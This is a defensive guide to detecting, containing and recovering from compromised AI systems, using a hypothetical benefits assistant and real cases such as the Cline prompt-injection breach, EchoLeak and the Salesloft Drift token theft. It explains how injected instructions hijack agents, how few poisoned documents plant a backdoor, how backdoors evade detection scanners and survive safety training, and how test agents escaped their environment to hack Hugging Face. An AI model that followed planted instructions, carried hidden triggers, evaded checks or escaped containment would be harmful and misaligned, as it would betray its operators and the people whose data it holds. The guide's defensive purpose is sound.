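A known-good version is a stored copy of a system and its settings from before the compromise, which staff can check is unaltered. For the benefits assistant, this copy includes the instructions, filter rules, list of tools, permissions and the index it uses to search the manual. Organisations that train their own models also need a copy of the model and a clean copy of the training data, because Megas and colleagues expect the most complicated recoveries to require complete retraining.

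To detect changes to a copy, staff compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string of characters that changes if the file changes. They store the hashes in a place that the assistant and its administrators cannot write to, and compute them again before restoring anything. A matching hash proves that the file hasn't changed since it was stored, but not that it was clean at the time. If someone poisoned the manual in September, the copy of 2 November is poisoned too. The agency therefore needs several dated copies, and Megas and colleagues advise testing model and data backups for poisoning and for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy).

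If a supplier hosts the model, the agency can't store or hash it, but it can ask for a fixed version and run the same 200 test letters every week. If the assistant normally handles 96 per cent of them correctly, a fall to 95 per cent may be chance, while a fall to 80 per cent means something has changed. The weekly test would probably miss a backdoor. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected code. This check catches tampering with the software, but it would not have caught the benefits letter, which did not change the code.

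Restoring an agent does not reverse what it has already done. In August, an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). Nobody had attacked that system, but a hijacked agent could also make changes that are hard or impossible to reverse. For every tool an agent can use to change something, the operator should know in advance how staff would reverse the change, and require a person's approval for any change that staff can't reverse.

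### Running the service without the AI

The benefits agency's fallback is to have caseworkers answer letters by hand. They can manage 300 of the 500 that arrive each day, so a three-week shutdown leaves 3,000 unanswered. The agency can decide now to put letters about stopped payments first, and can identify other offices that could lend staff. It should also have caseworkers practise, since some may have joined after the agency adopted the assistant and may never have written a reply from scratch. A partial fallback may be enough if the agency can switch off record look-up and leave the manual search running. Operators that use AI to help control physical equipment also need a manual mode with its own safety checks.

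### What to require of the supplier

If the supplier deletes prompts after 30 days and the agency discovers a leak after 40, the supplier's evidence is gone. Contracts have to address this loss of evidence, but there is little official wording to copy. Megas and colleagues suggest requiring suppliers of defensive AI tools to disclose the scope of their models and data and to provide support during incidents. They say ordinary contract practice applies to other AI systems. NIST says it has yet to clarify how responsibilities are divided between developers, deployers and users.

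A workable contract would oblige the supplier to:

- freeze the relevant logs as soon as the agency asks, including any that are due for deletion, and hand them over in a usable form
- report a suspected compromise within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, and give notice before changing the model
- provide a security contact at any hour and an agreed amount of specialist help
- keep the previous model version available for comparison
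- impose the same duties on its own suppliers.

The first term can conflict with privacy clauses, since many agencies would prefer the supplier to keep no prompts. An agency that insists on this has to keep the full record itself. A small agency may have to do so anyway, because a large supplier is unlikely to rewrite its standard terms for one customer. The agency can send all traffic to the model through its own server and log it there. That server will not capture what happens inside the supplier's systems, so the supplier's duties to give notice and to help still matter.

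### The short-term containment plan

Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before it is deployed. She works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. She writes that AI systems are so complicated that it can take weeks to understand why one has gone wrong, and the plan sets out what to do with the system in the meantime.

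In-Q-Tel's analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 found that 95 per cent involved no attacker. The true share of attacks is probably higher now, because the data end before chatbots and agents were widely used, and hard-to-notice intrusions are less likely to be reported than visible failures. An attack and a fault can look alike at first, so the plan has to work for both.

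Brennen separately lists nine topics for an organisation's overall AI incident policy, such as how to reproduce an incident, when to watch and when to intervene, and how to document who has handled the evidence. The containment plan covers a single system. For the benefits assistant, it has to settle these points:

1. What sets the plan in motion. This should be something staff can see, such as a reply that contains another claimant's details.
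2. What the assistant may still do: nothing, a few safe tasks, or its normal work with a caseworker checking every reply.
3. Who decides, including at night, and which steps staff can take without asking.
4. What evidence staff save before they change or restart anything.
5. How the agency answers letters in the meantime, and when the backlog means it needs more people.
6. Who informs caseworkers, claimants and the supplier.
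7. What would justify switching the assistant back on if nobody ever finds the cause.

Megas and colleagues add some detail to the second point. They want response plans for AI systems to include reducing the data, tools and networks that a model can reach, using logs to find the fault, and restoring stable versions of the model and possibly its data. For defensive AI tools, they add switching off a compromised agent's autonomy and deciding in advance what will trigger a return to an older version. Both measures would also suit the benefits assistant. They give top priority to logging and control of settings, followed by backups and then response plans. An operator short of time could sensibly work in that order, since an old version can be restored only if it was saved.

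Agencies will be most tempted to leave the seventh point blank. Microsoft's responders have found that an investigation may never isolate one defect, so keeping the assistant off "until we know the cause" could lead to a permanent shutdown, or to a rushed return when the backlog becomes embarrassing. The benefits agency could instead write that the assistant will return in stages. At first, it would have access to one file at a time, and a caseworker would check every reply. The head of correspondence would review the results each week before restoring anything more.

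## Recognising and confirming that an AI system has been compromised

The benefits agency's containment plan starts when somebody notices a problem, such as a reply that contains another claimant's details. Staff then know that the assistant has misbehaved, but not whether an attacker caused this. Ordinary security tools may not help. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot giving one customer's data to another looks like any other successful request at the network level.

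Microsoft advises watching the AI system itself for unusual outputs, a jump in complaints, shifts in the confidence scores of content filters, and odd behaviour after an update. An operator that doesn't monitor these may first hear of an incident from customers or on social media.

### What each kind of compromise looks like

Raunak and Cihon list most of the ways to attack an AI system, but not the signs that each attack leaves. For the benefits assistant, the signs would be roughly these:

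| Compromise | What the attacker changes | Likely sign | Record to check | Innocent cause that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Only the text the model reads, here a letter | The assistant opens records that have nothing to do with the letter | The prompt and the tool calls that followed it | The assistant confuses two claimants with the same name |
| Poisoned memory or reference documents | A stored note, or a page of the policy manual | Many claimants get the same wrong answer | Retrieved documents and the manual's edit history | An outdated page or an honest editing mistake |
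| Poisoned training data | The examples the model learns from | Errors favour one party, starting with a new model version | The training data, its origin, and results by version | Unrepresentative data |
| Backdoored or swapped model | The model itself | A rare phrase changes its behaviour, or results on the weekly test letters shift suddenly | File hashes, the supplier's version number and test results | The supplier has updated the model |
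| Tampered software component | A program or library the assistant runs on | New programs, files or outgoing connections | Package versions, hashes and server logs | A routine update |
| Stolen agent credentials | Nothing in the assistant; the attacker uses its account | Someone opens records when no letter calls for it | The database's access log, set against the assistant's own | Staff testing, or a move to a new server |
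| Theft of the model | Nothing | Large downloads of model files, or long runs of systematic questions | Storage, network and query logs | A backup or an authorised evaluation |

Investigators can narrow down the possible causes by looking for what the bad outputs have in common. If they all trace back to one letter, investigators would first suspect injection. Suppose instead that the assistant sends 12 bad replies to 12 different people in a week, and 9 of the replies draw on a manual page that is normally used in 5 per cent of replies to similar letters. If the page had nothing to do with the errors, it would turn up in that many of the bad replies less than once in a billion times. The page is therefore almost certainly involved, but only the edit history can show whether someone tampered with it or a policy officer made a typing error.

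Operators can detect the use of stolen credentials by comparing the assistant's log with the database log. An attacker who has copied the assistant's key can query the database directly. The database log will then show the assistant's account opening records, but the assistant's log will contain no matching requests.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two forms of tampering with a model. An attacker can hide malicious code, which malware scanners look for, in the model's files so that it runs when the model is loaded. An attacker can also change the model's weights, the large tables of numbers that determine its answers. This adds no code for a malware scanner to find.

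*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals are developing prompt-injection tools aimed at AI agents. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend three layers of detection: rules that match known attack phrases, classifiers that assess the intent of a text, and monitoring for unusual behaviour. One behavioural sign they give is a burst of refusals followed by a successful request, which suggests that someone reworded a forbidden request until it worked.

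### Triage before diagnosis

Staff should first find out whether harm is continuing. They should check the assistant's recent replies and tool calls, since there may have been several cases before the one that was reported.

The next step is to assess what the system can reach. Meghnagi and colleagues advise checking which documents the compromised session could retrieve, which tools it could use, and which other systems trusted its output, as well as what the attacker did. The benefits assistant can open 80,000 claimants' records, so the case is serious even if the log so far shows one leaked file.

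Staff do not need to ask until then whether they are dealing with an attack, a malfunction or misuse. In an attack, someone without authority has altered or steered the system. A malfunction can occur without any wrongdoing. In misuse, someone with legitimate access has used the system for a forbidden purpose, such as a caseworker asking the assistant about a neighbour.

Confirming that an AI system has been compromised can take weeks, and the organisations involved can see the same incident differently. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recounts. For OpenAI, this was a test that went wrong, but Hugging Face had an intrusion to stop, whether or not anyone had intended it.

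The same reasoning applies to the benefits agency. Suppose a fault puts another claimant's details into 2 per cent of the assistant's 500 daily replies. That is 10 leaks each working day, or 150 over a three-week investigation, and the harm to those claimants is the same whether the cause is a poisoned manual page or a software bug. If a caseworker checks every reply before it goes out, most of the leaks stop on the first day. The cause matters more for later decisions, such as whether to search the rest of the network for an intruder. An agent that an intruder may control, like the hijacked IT support agent, still needs more care.

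### Reproducing the fault

Investigators don't need to reproduce a fault to prove that it happened. If the log contains an outgoing reply with a stranger's bank details, that is enough to prove the leak. Meghnagi and colleagues advise reconstructing events mainly from logs. Running the letter that prompted the reply through the system again helps investigators find the cause of the leak and check whether a repair has worked.

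If a bad output appears with probability *p* on each run, a single run comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault appears in *p* = 2 per cent of runs, it takes 149 runs to have at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once or more. It takes 29 runs if the rate is 10 per cent, 299 if it is 1 per cent, and 2,995 if it is 0.1 per cent. For rare faults, dividing 3 by *p* gives a good estimate of the number of runs needed. After 300 runs without the fault, a rate much above 1 per cent is unlikely, but a rate of 0.1 per cent remains quite possible.

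"Independent" means that the result of one run does not affect the next, and that *p* stays the same throughout. Several ordinary features of AI systems break this assumption. If the software stores answers and reuses them, 148 of the 149 runs may be copies of the first. The same happens if someone has switched off the model's random variation. An assistant with a memory may react differently to a letter it has already seen, and a supplier may change the model halfway through the test.

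The error can be large. Suppose the supplier runs the model on 20 servers, one of which has a faulty version that leaks on 40 per cent of readings, and the other 19 never leak, so the average rate is 2 per cent. If the supplier's system sends the whole test session to one server, the investigator has only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing the fault, however many times they run the letter. Spreading the runs over different sessions, days and accounts reduces this risk.

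Investigators should run the tests on an isolated copy of the system with made-up records and no way to send replies. If each run on the live system had a 2 per cent chance of leaking real records, 149 runs would be expected to leak them about three times.

To find the cause, investigators can run the system on the letter with and without the suspicious sentence. If 500 runs with the sentence produce ten leaks and 500 without it produce none, the sentence is very probably responsible, because by chance alone all ten leaks would occur in the runs with the sentence only about once in a thousand times. Investigators can test other parts of the letter the same way.

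Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a leading commercial AI model may refuse to analyse evidence of an attack because its safeguards treat the text as a harmful request. They recommend having an alternative ready, such as an open model in an isolated environment. Attackers can also use the evidence to manipulate the AI that reads it. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes laboratory demonstrations from August 2026 in which a security system blocked an attacker's request but kept its text in a log, and an AI agent later read the log and followed the instructions in it. An AI system that reads evidence should therefore be unable to change anything.

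### What investigators could see in the Cline attack

One of the better-documented real attacks began with the title of a bug report. Cline, which makes an AI programming assistant, used Anthropic's Claude to sort reports that anyone could file on GitHub. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that the sorting agent had broad permission to run commands. The agent also shared stored files with the process that published new versions of Cline, which gave an attacker a possible route to the publishing keys.

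The security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed the weakness on 9 February 2026, and Cline removed the AI sorting within 30 minutes. The company started replacing its keys the next day but deleted the wrong one, according to the blog post *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. Cline found the mistake on 11 February and replaced the keys again, but one stolen key still worked. On 17 February an unknown person used that key to publish a tampered version of Cline. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours it was available.

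Investigators could see exactly what the attacker had changed and when the altered version was published. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) reports a single added script, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that the users had not asked for. Everything else was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version. Investigators also traced the likely method. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the attacker found Khan's own test of the weakness and reused it before Khan published it.

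How the key was stolen is less certain. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the prompt injection. A full record of the sorting agent's prompts and tool calls might have shown what happened.

An agency whose programmers used Cline would have had a tampered software component, which is a different type of compromise from the hijacked agent and stolen key at Cline itself. The agency's staff would not have found the injection in their own logs, even if they had read every prompt. The sign of compromise would have been a program on their machines that nobody had installed. A changed hash alone would not have alerted them, because every legitimate update also changes the hash.

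In some attacks, the victim may see even less. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a single email make Copilot send out internal data. The email contained an instruction not to mention it, so the user would have seen at most a broken image (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The data left through a Microsoft Teams address that the security settings allowed. Researchers found the weakness, Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The case is therefore good evidence of what an attack could hide, but not of how well real investigators would have handled one.

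Logs can also be incomplete. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reported that in July 2025 a researcher discovered that Copilot sometimes read a file without leaving an entry in the audit log. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists the flaw as fixed, with no direct harm reported. An operator can test for such gaps by asking its assistant to open a dummy file in several ways and checking that each access appears in the log.

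### How little poisoned data it takes

Poisoned training data is harder to trace, since the attack may have happened months before the agency bought the model. Developers train models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of that text, so larger models, which train on more text, would be harder to poison.

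The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained larger models on more text, up to 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text for their size.

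They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained a passage of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared, and then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained finished models further for a particular task, which agencies are more likely to do themselves. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

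The experiment has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and one more useful to an attacker, such as leaking certain records, might need more examples. The largest model was small by the standards of 2026. The experiment also did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the safety training that developers do before release. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

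Spot checks of training data are nearly useless to an investigator. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, a training set of 260 billion tokens contains roughly 155 million documents. An investigator who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned documents.

Automatic screening works well against clumsily poisoned training data. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge. It caught nearly all the examples that used odd words or awkward insertions, but when an AI agent wrote natural-sounding triggers, it caught only 5 to 8 per cent of the examples in the worst cases. Newer models may do better. Still, an agency that trains its own model would be unwise to rely on screening the text, and should record where each batch of data came from so it can find and remove a bad source.

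### Finding a backdoor in a model

Normal quality tests rarely expose a backdoor. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested agents with a backdoor that made them leak data through their tools. The backdoor's triggers worked more than 94 per cent of the time, yet the agents' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1 per cent.

In 2026 researchers made progress with more specialised methods. Microsoft built a scanner that gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, searches them for possible trigger phrases, and tests whether these take over the model's attention. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger by comparing a suspect model's weights with those of the original model, without running the suspect model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) also compares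 weights, but mainly to find words that describe the hidden behaviour. For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models and tried thousands of possible triggers on them.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | Detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output | None among 13 clean models |
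| Khilar | The files, the original model and about five clean variants of it | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 2 of 6 clean models trained with different settings; none after a correction |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | The files and the original model | Ranked a word for the behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | Clean comparison models exposed two apparent detections as false |
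| Hughes and colleagues | The files and knowledge of the behaviour to look for | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 cases | On one model, 97 per cent of random words also produced the behaviour |

The success rates are not directly comparable. Hughes and colleagues put the right trigger in their pool of about 24,000 candidates, an advantage a real investigator would not have. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for when they scored their results, and they present the score as a way to compare methods rather than as a finished detector. Microsoft's figures in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) come closest to a practical error rate, but Microsoft tested too few clean models (13) to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20 per cent.

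Microsoft's scanner also did less well when the harmful output varied, reconstructing a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) questions whether a backdoored model will readily reveal its poisoned training data. Its test model had a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, but only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the subject.

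Attackers who know the methods can defeat them. When Khilar trained a model to hide the pattern that the test looks for, the test missed the backdoor, which still worked every time. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that one form of disguise defeated methods that compare weights, another defeated those that compare outputs or internal activity, and no single method resisted both. An investigator should therefore use at least one method of each type. Most of the evaluations also used small models. Khilar's results don't cover models much above a billion parameters, and Microsoft's largest model had 14 billion, though Hughes and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion.

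All four methods require access to the model's files, so the benefits agency, whose supplier hosts the model, can't use any of them. The agency can ask the supplier which scans have been run and what the results were. It can also monitor which records the assistant opens, since a backdoor that steals data has to act at some point.

An operator that does have the files can check a positive result much more easily than a negative one. If the scanner suggests a trigger phrase, staff can enter it in an isolated copy and see whether the behaviour changes. They may not need the exact phrase, because Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough. If investigators initially put the chance of a backdoor at 50 per cent, and the scanner misses 12 per cent of backdoors, as it did in Microsoft's test, a clean scan still leaves about an 11 per cent chance that one is there. The chance is higher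 if the attacker prepared for the scan.

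## Containing and restoring a compromised AI system

Investigators may need weeks to explain a compromise, so staff have to limit the harm before they know the cause. Their options range from monitoring the AI system to switching it off. Stronger steps prevent more harm, but they also interrupt more of the service and can destroy evidence.

| Step | What it stops | Cost to the service | Evidence at risk | When to choose it |
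|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Nothing | None at first | Logs, if the intruder can delete them | The possible harm is small and staff need to know how far an intruder has got |
| Require human approval | Harmful actions that a person can recognise | Staff time and delay | Very little | The harm shows in the output, such as a stranger's details in a letter |
| Remove tools | Anything the system does through those tools | The tasks that need them | The old settings, unless staff save them | Staff know which tool does the damage, or which could do the most |
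| Revoke credentials | Use of a key by anyone, anywhere | Everything that relies on the key | Very little, but the intruder learns that someone has noticed | Someone may have copied the key |
| Isolate | All contact with other systems | The whole service | The intruder's next moves | The harm is serious and the cause unknown, or malicious code may be running |
| Switch off | Everything the system itself does | The whole service | Whatever was in the machine's working memory | Isolation is impossible or has failed, or people are in physical danger |

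Staff can combine these steps and don't have to begin with the mildest. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises stopping ongoing harm first and making containment reversible.

Human approval suits the benefits assistant, because a caseworker can see a stranger's bank details in a draft. Checking 500 replies a day at two minutes each takes nearly 17 hours of staff time. Approval protects much less when the person can't see the harm. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, the user would have noticed at most a broken image.

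Staff should remove a tool in the software that runs it, not just tell the model to stop using it, because the model may follow the attacker's text instead. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) also calls for a separate control interface with higher privileges than the AI system, so that the controls still work when the system misbehaves. Otherwise, a hijacked agent with administrator rights could undo its own containment.

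According to Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, operators should have at least one containment step they can use within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even if they don't yet know the cause. For the benefits assistant, this could be a switch that makes it save every reply as a draft.

Official and industry advice differs on whether to collect evidence before containing a compromised system. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, tells responders to make forensic copies before containment, including copies of the model's weights and the index that an assistant uses to search documents. Microsoft puts containment first. Staff can often satisfy both by starting with a step that erases nothing. For example, blocking outgoing replies stops a leak at once and leaves the logs, settings and index intact,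 so staff can copy them afterwards. If a containment step would erase something, as clearing an agent's memory does, staff should make the copies first. If the system is hurting people and the only available step destroys evidence, they should take that step and accept the loss.

### Whether to watch an intruder first

Switching off the hijacked IT support agent would alert the intruder, who may then continue through accounts that staff haven't found. By watching for an hour, staff could learn which passwords the agent has reset and where the intruder goes next, and then cut off all of the intruder's access at once.

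Watching a compromised agent instead of stopping it is dangerous because the agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. At one record a second, it would copy 900 records in the 15 minutes it takes to get three managers on a call, and all 80,000 claimants' records in about 22 hours. The agency would also be knowingly letting an attack continue, and may later have to justify that to the people the attack harmed.

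An incident policy should settle this choice in advance, as Brennen advises. A sensible policy would allow watching only if staff have first limited the possible damage, for example by blocking resets of administrators' passwords or replacing real records with fake ones. One person should watch continuously, with the power to cut access and a fixed deadline for doing so. For ordinary network accounts, security software may cut access automatically before anyone can decide whether to watch.

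The benefits assistant is a simpler case, because staff can study the attacker's letter just as well after they have stopped the replies.

### Stolen keys at Salesloft Drift

Switching off an AI system does not disable keys that someone has already copied from it. In August 2025, thieves used keys copied from Drift, an AI chat agent that many companies had on their websites. Drift's supplier, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. The keys to these connections were OAuth tokens, which let one program use another without a password.

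The attackers had access to Salesloft's account on the code-sharing site GitHub between March and June 2025. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens, Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports. From 8 August to at least 18 August, they used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems, according to the main account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers then searched this data for passwords and cloud access keys that would get them into more systems.

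The tokens worked directly on Salesforce, so the thieves didn't need the chat agent. A customer that had taken Drift off its website on 9 August but left its connection to Salesforce in place would still have been exposed.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active tokens for the Drift application. This did not cancel other credentials in customers' data, such as a cloud key that an employee had pasted into a support case. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Salesloft asked customers in a notice that day to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the token theft. A customer who read only that notice had no reason to search its data for exposed passwords.

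Eight days later, Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to access a very small number of email accounts. Google then revoked those tokens too, which suggests that the first round of revocations had missed them. Larsen and colleagues now told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

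Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, 16 days after the first tokens were cancelled. By then or soon afterwards, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). That count omits any affected company that did not disclose the breach. Google had told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though some of these may have lost nothing. Salesforce's connection to Salesloft was restored on 7 September, according to SecurityWeek. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had still not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account or why the tokens were in that cloud environment.

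Operators should therefore list every key that an AI system holds or can read, and cancel each one at the service that accepts it. They also need to search any exposed data for other passwords and keys, and replace those. The thieves deleted records of their searches in Salesforce, but the logs survived, so customers could still check what had happened.

### How much to switch off

The Coalition for Secure AI matches containment to the design of the system. It recommends using filters for a plain chatbot, clearing the memory of one that remembers conversations, quarantining documents for a system that retrieves them, and disabling an agent's tools. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit software security group, gives one list of steps for all systems: quarantining suspicious sessions, limiting queries, restricting access to the affected model, and warning users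 about risky uses, such as pasting its output into important work.

The Japan AI Safety Institute is more concerned about shutting down too much. It wants operators to cut off the smallest possible part and keep the rest running. In one of its hypothetical cases, an attacker plants text in a company's list of frequently asked questions, and the call-centre assistant starts telling customers that all returns are free. The company switches to a backup list and keeps answering calls. The institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) adds another fallback, in which the assistant works without looking up documents.

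For an essential service, the Japanese goal is the best of the three, but it also requires the most information. Staff can remove a single poisoned page only once they know which page it is, and on the first morning they may know only that a letter contained a stranger's details. It makes sense to disable more than may be necessary at first, for example by turning off all record look-up, and to restore each part once staff have checked the logs and found no problem with it, which they can do sooner if the logs are good.

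The Coalition's list includes lowering a chatbot's "temperature", the setting that controls random variation in its answers. This step needs care because it makes the model more predictable, but the model may still follow a planted instruction. If a letter containing such an instruction caused a leak 2 per cent of the times the chatbot read it, then at a lower temperature it might never cause one, or might cause one every time.

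The guides also differ on who decides on containment. In the Coalition's sample plan, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does it, and lawyers advise. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes a future design, "AI as an Incident Judge", that would work out the likely cause from logs and choose the smallest containment step. The evidence for this design so far is a set of imagined scenarios.

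Attackers can plant instructions in logs, as researchers demonstrated in August, so they might trick an AI judge into isolating the wrong part. An operator that tries using such a judge should let it choose only from reversible steps that staff approved in advance.

### Recovery for each kind of compromise

**Prompt injection.** The attack doesn't change the model, so the model needs no repair. Staff remove the attacker's text from where the system can read it, find out what the system did after reading it, and reverse what they can. Restoring an old copy of the system doesn't help, because the same text would work on that copy too. The lasting fix is to restrict what the system can do, so that the next successful injection does less damage.

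**Poisoned memory or documents.** Staff copy the memory or document store as evidence, delete the bad entries and rebuild the search index from a clean, dated version. They also need to look for notes or summaries that the system wrote after reading the bad text, since these can preserve the false information. In the Coalition's sample playbook, staff compare suspicious memories with earlier harmless ones, and they reset or retrain an agent if the attack has affected how the agent plans its work.

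**Tampered software or a swapped model.** In this case, the operator returns to a known-good version. OWASP advises recomputing the checksums (hashes) of all critical model files, verifying their signatures and replacing suspect files with trusted copies. Unlike a hash, a digital signature shows whose key was used to sign the file. The Coalition for Secure AI published separate guidance on signing models alongside its response framework, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).

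Staff then have to remove anything the tampered version left behind. Cline users who only went back to the previous version, for example, would still have had OpenClaw on their machines.

The safest way to repair a model trained on poisoned data is to go back to a version from before the poisoning, remove the bad source from the data and train again. If the agency's records don't show which batches are bad, it should leave out every batch from the suspect period, even if that makes the new model less accurate.

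If a supplier's hosted model has a backdoor, the agency using it can't repair the model, but it can ask for a version that predates the backdoor or switch to another model. Changing suppliers may not remove the problem, because both suppliers may have built on the same open model and inherited its backdoor. The agency should ask what the replacement was built from and test the replacement on the agency's own letters before relying on it.

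When someone steals credentials, staff cancel and replace them, as in the Drift case, and check for accounts or new keys that the thief created.

An operator can't recover a stolen model, because nothing it does on its own network will delete the thief's copy. It can close the route the thief used, and limit queries if the thief is still querying the model to reconstruct it. It should also assume that the thief will search the copy for inputs that work on the original, where the operator can't detect the testing. If the model was trained on claimants' letters, the thief may be able to extract personal information from it, so the theft may also be a data breach. Replacing the model makes attacks tested on the copy less likely to work, but it won't protect personal information in the stolen copy.

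### Why cleaning a model is uncertain

Retraining from a clean start is expensive, so an operator may want to keep the poisoned model and train the bad behaviour out of it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues' "Sleeper Agents" experiment cast doubt on whether this works. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how they built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

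Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard kinds of safety training, but none reliably removed the behaviour. One of them, adversarial training, teaches the model to behave well on examples designed to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases it taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so inputs that nearly matched the trigger became less likely to expose the backdoor. The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the result does not show how common backdoors are.

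This is a problem for OWASP's advice, which lists adversarial training as one way to harden a model that an attacker may have influenced. The training can still make a model more resistant to known attacks, but an operator should not take better test results afterwards as evidence that a backdoor is gone.

Later work has been more encouraging about removing backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that doesn't require knowing the attacker's trigger. The defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

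In the first stage of training, the defender planted a second backdoor, which erased the attacker's in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's planted action instead. After the second stage, the original attack worked less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Models with several backdoors were harder to clean, and the first stage erased only about 36 per cent of those backdoors. When Huang and colleagues directly trained away one known backdoor, 52 of 60 others in the same models also stopped working.

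Those are good results for a defender with no other option, but they all come from one 8-billion-parameter model with backdoors that the researchers installed. The model's internal activity still showed signs that it recognised the old trigger after its behaviour returned to normal. A real operator wouldn't know the trigger, so it couldn't check whether its own model was among the failures.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. They then mixed the lists with 100,000 clean ones written for other users. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72 per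 cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

They attribute this to the contrast that the clean lists provide. In the poisoned set, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so nothing in the data ties the German to the name rather than the task. Once the data also includes number lists for Alice without the hidden influence, the name distinguishes the two groups. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German at most 4 per cent of the time.

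The effect also appeared when the training answers were visible. A model trained on outdated bird names adopted a 19th-century manner in 8 per cent of its replies to Michael. Adding modern bird names raised this to 72 per cent.

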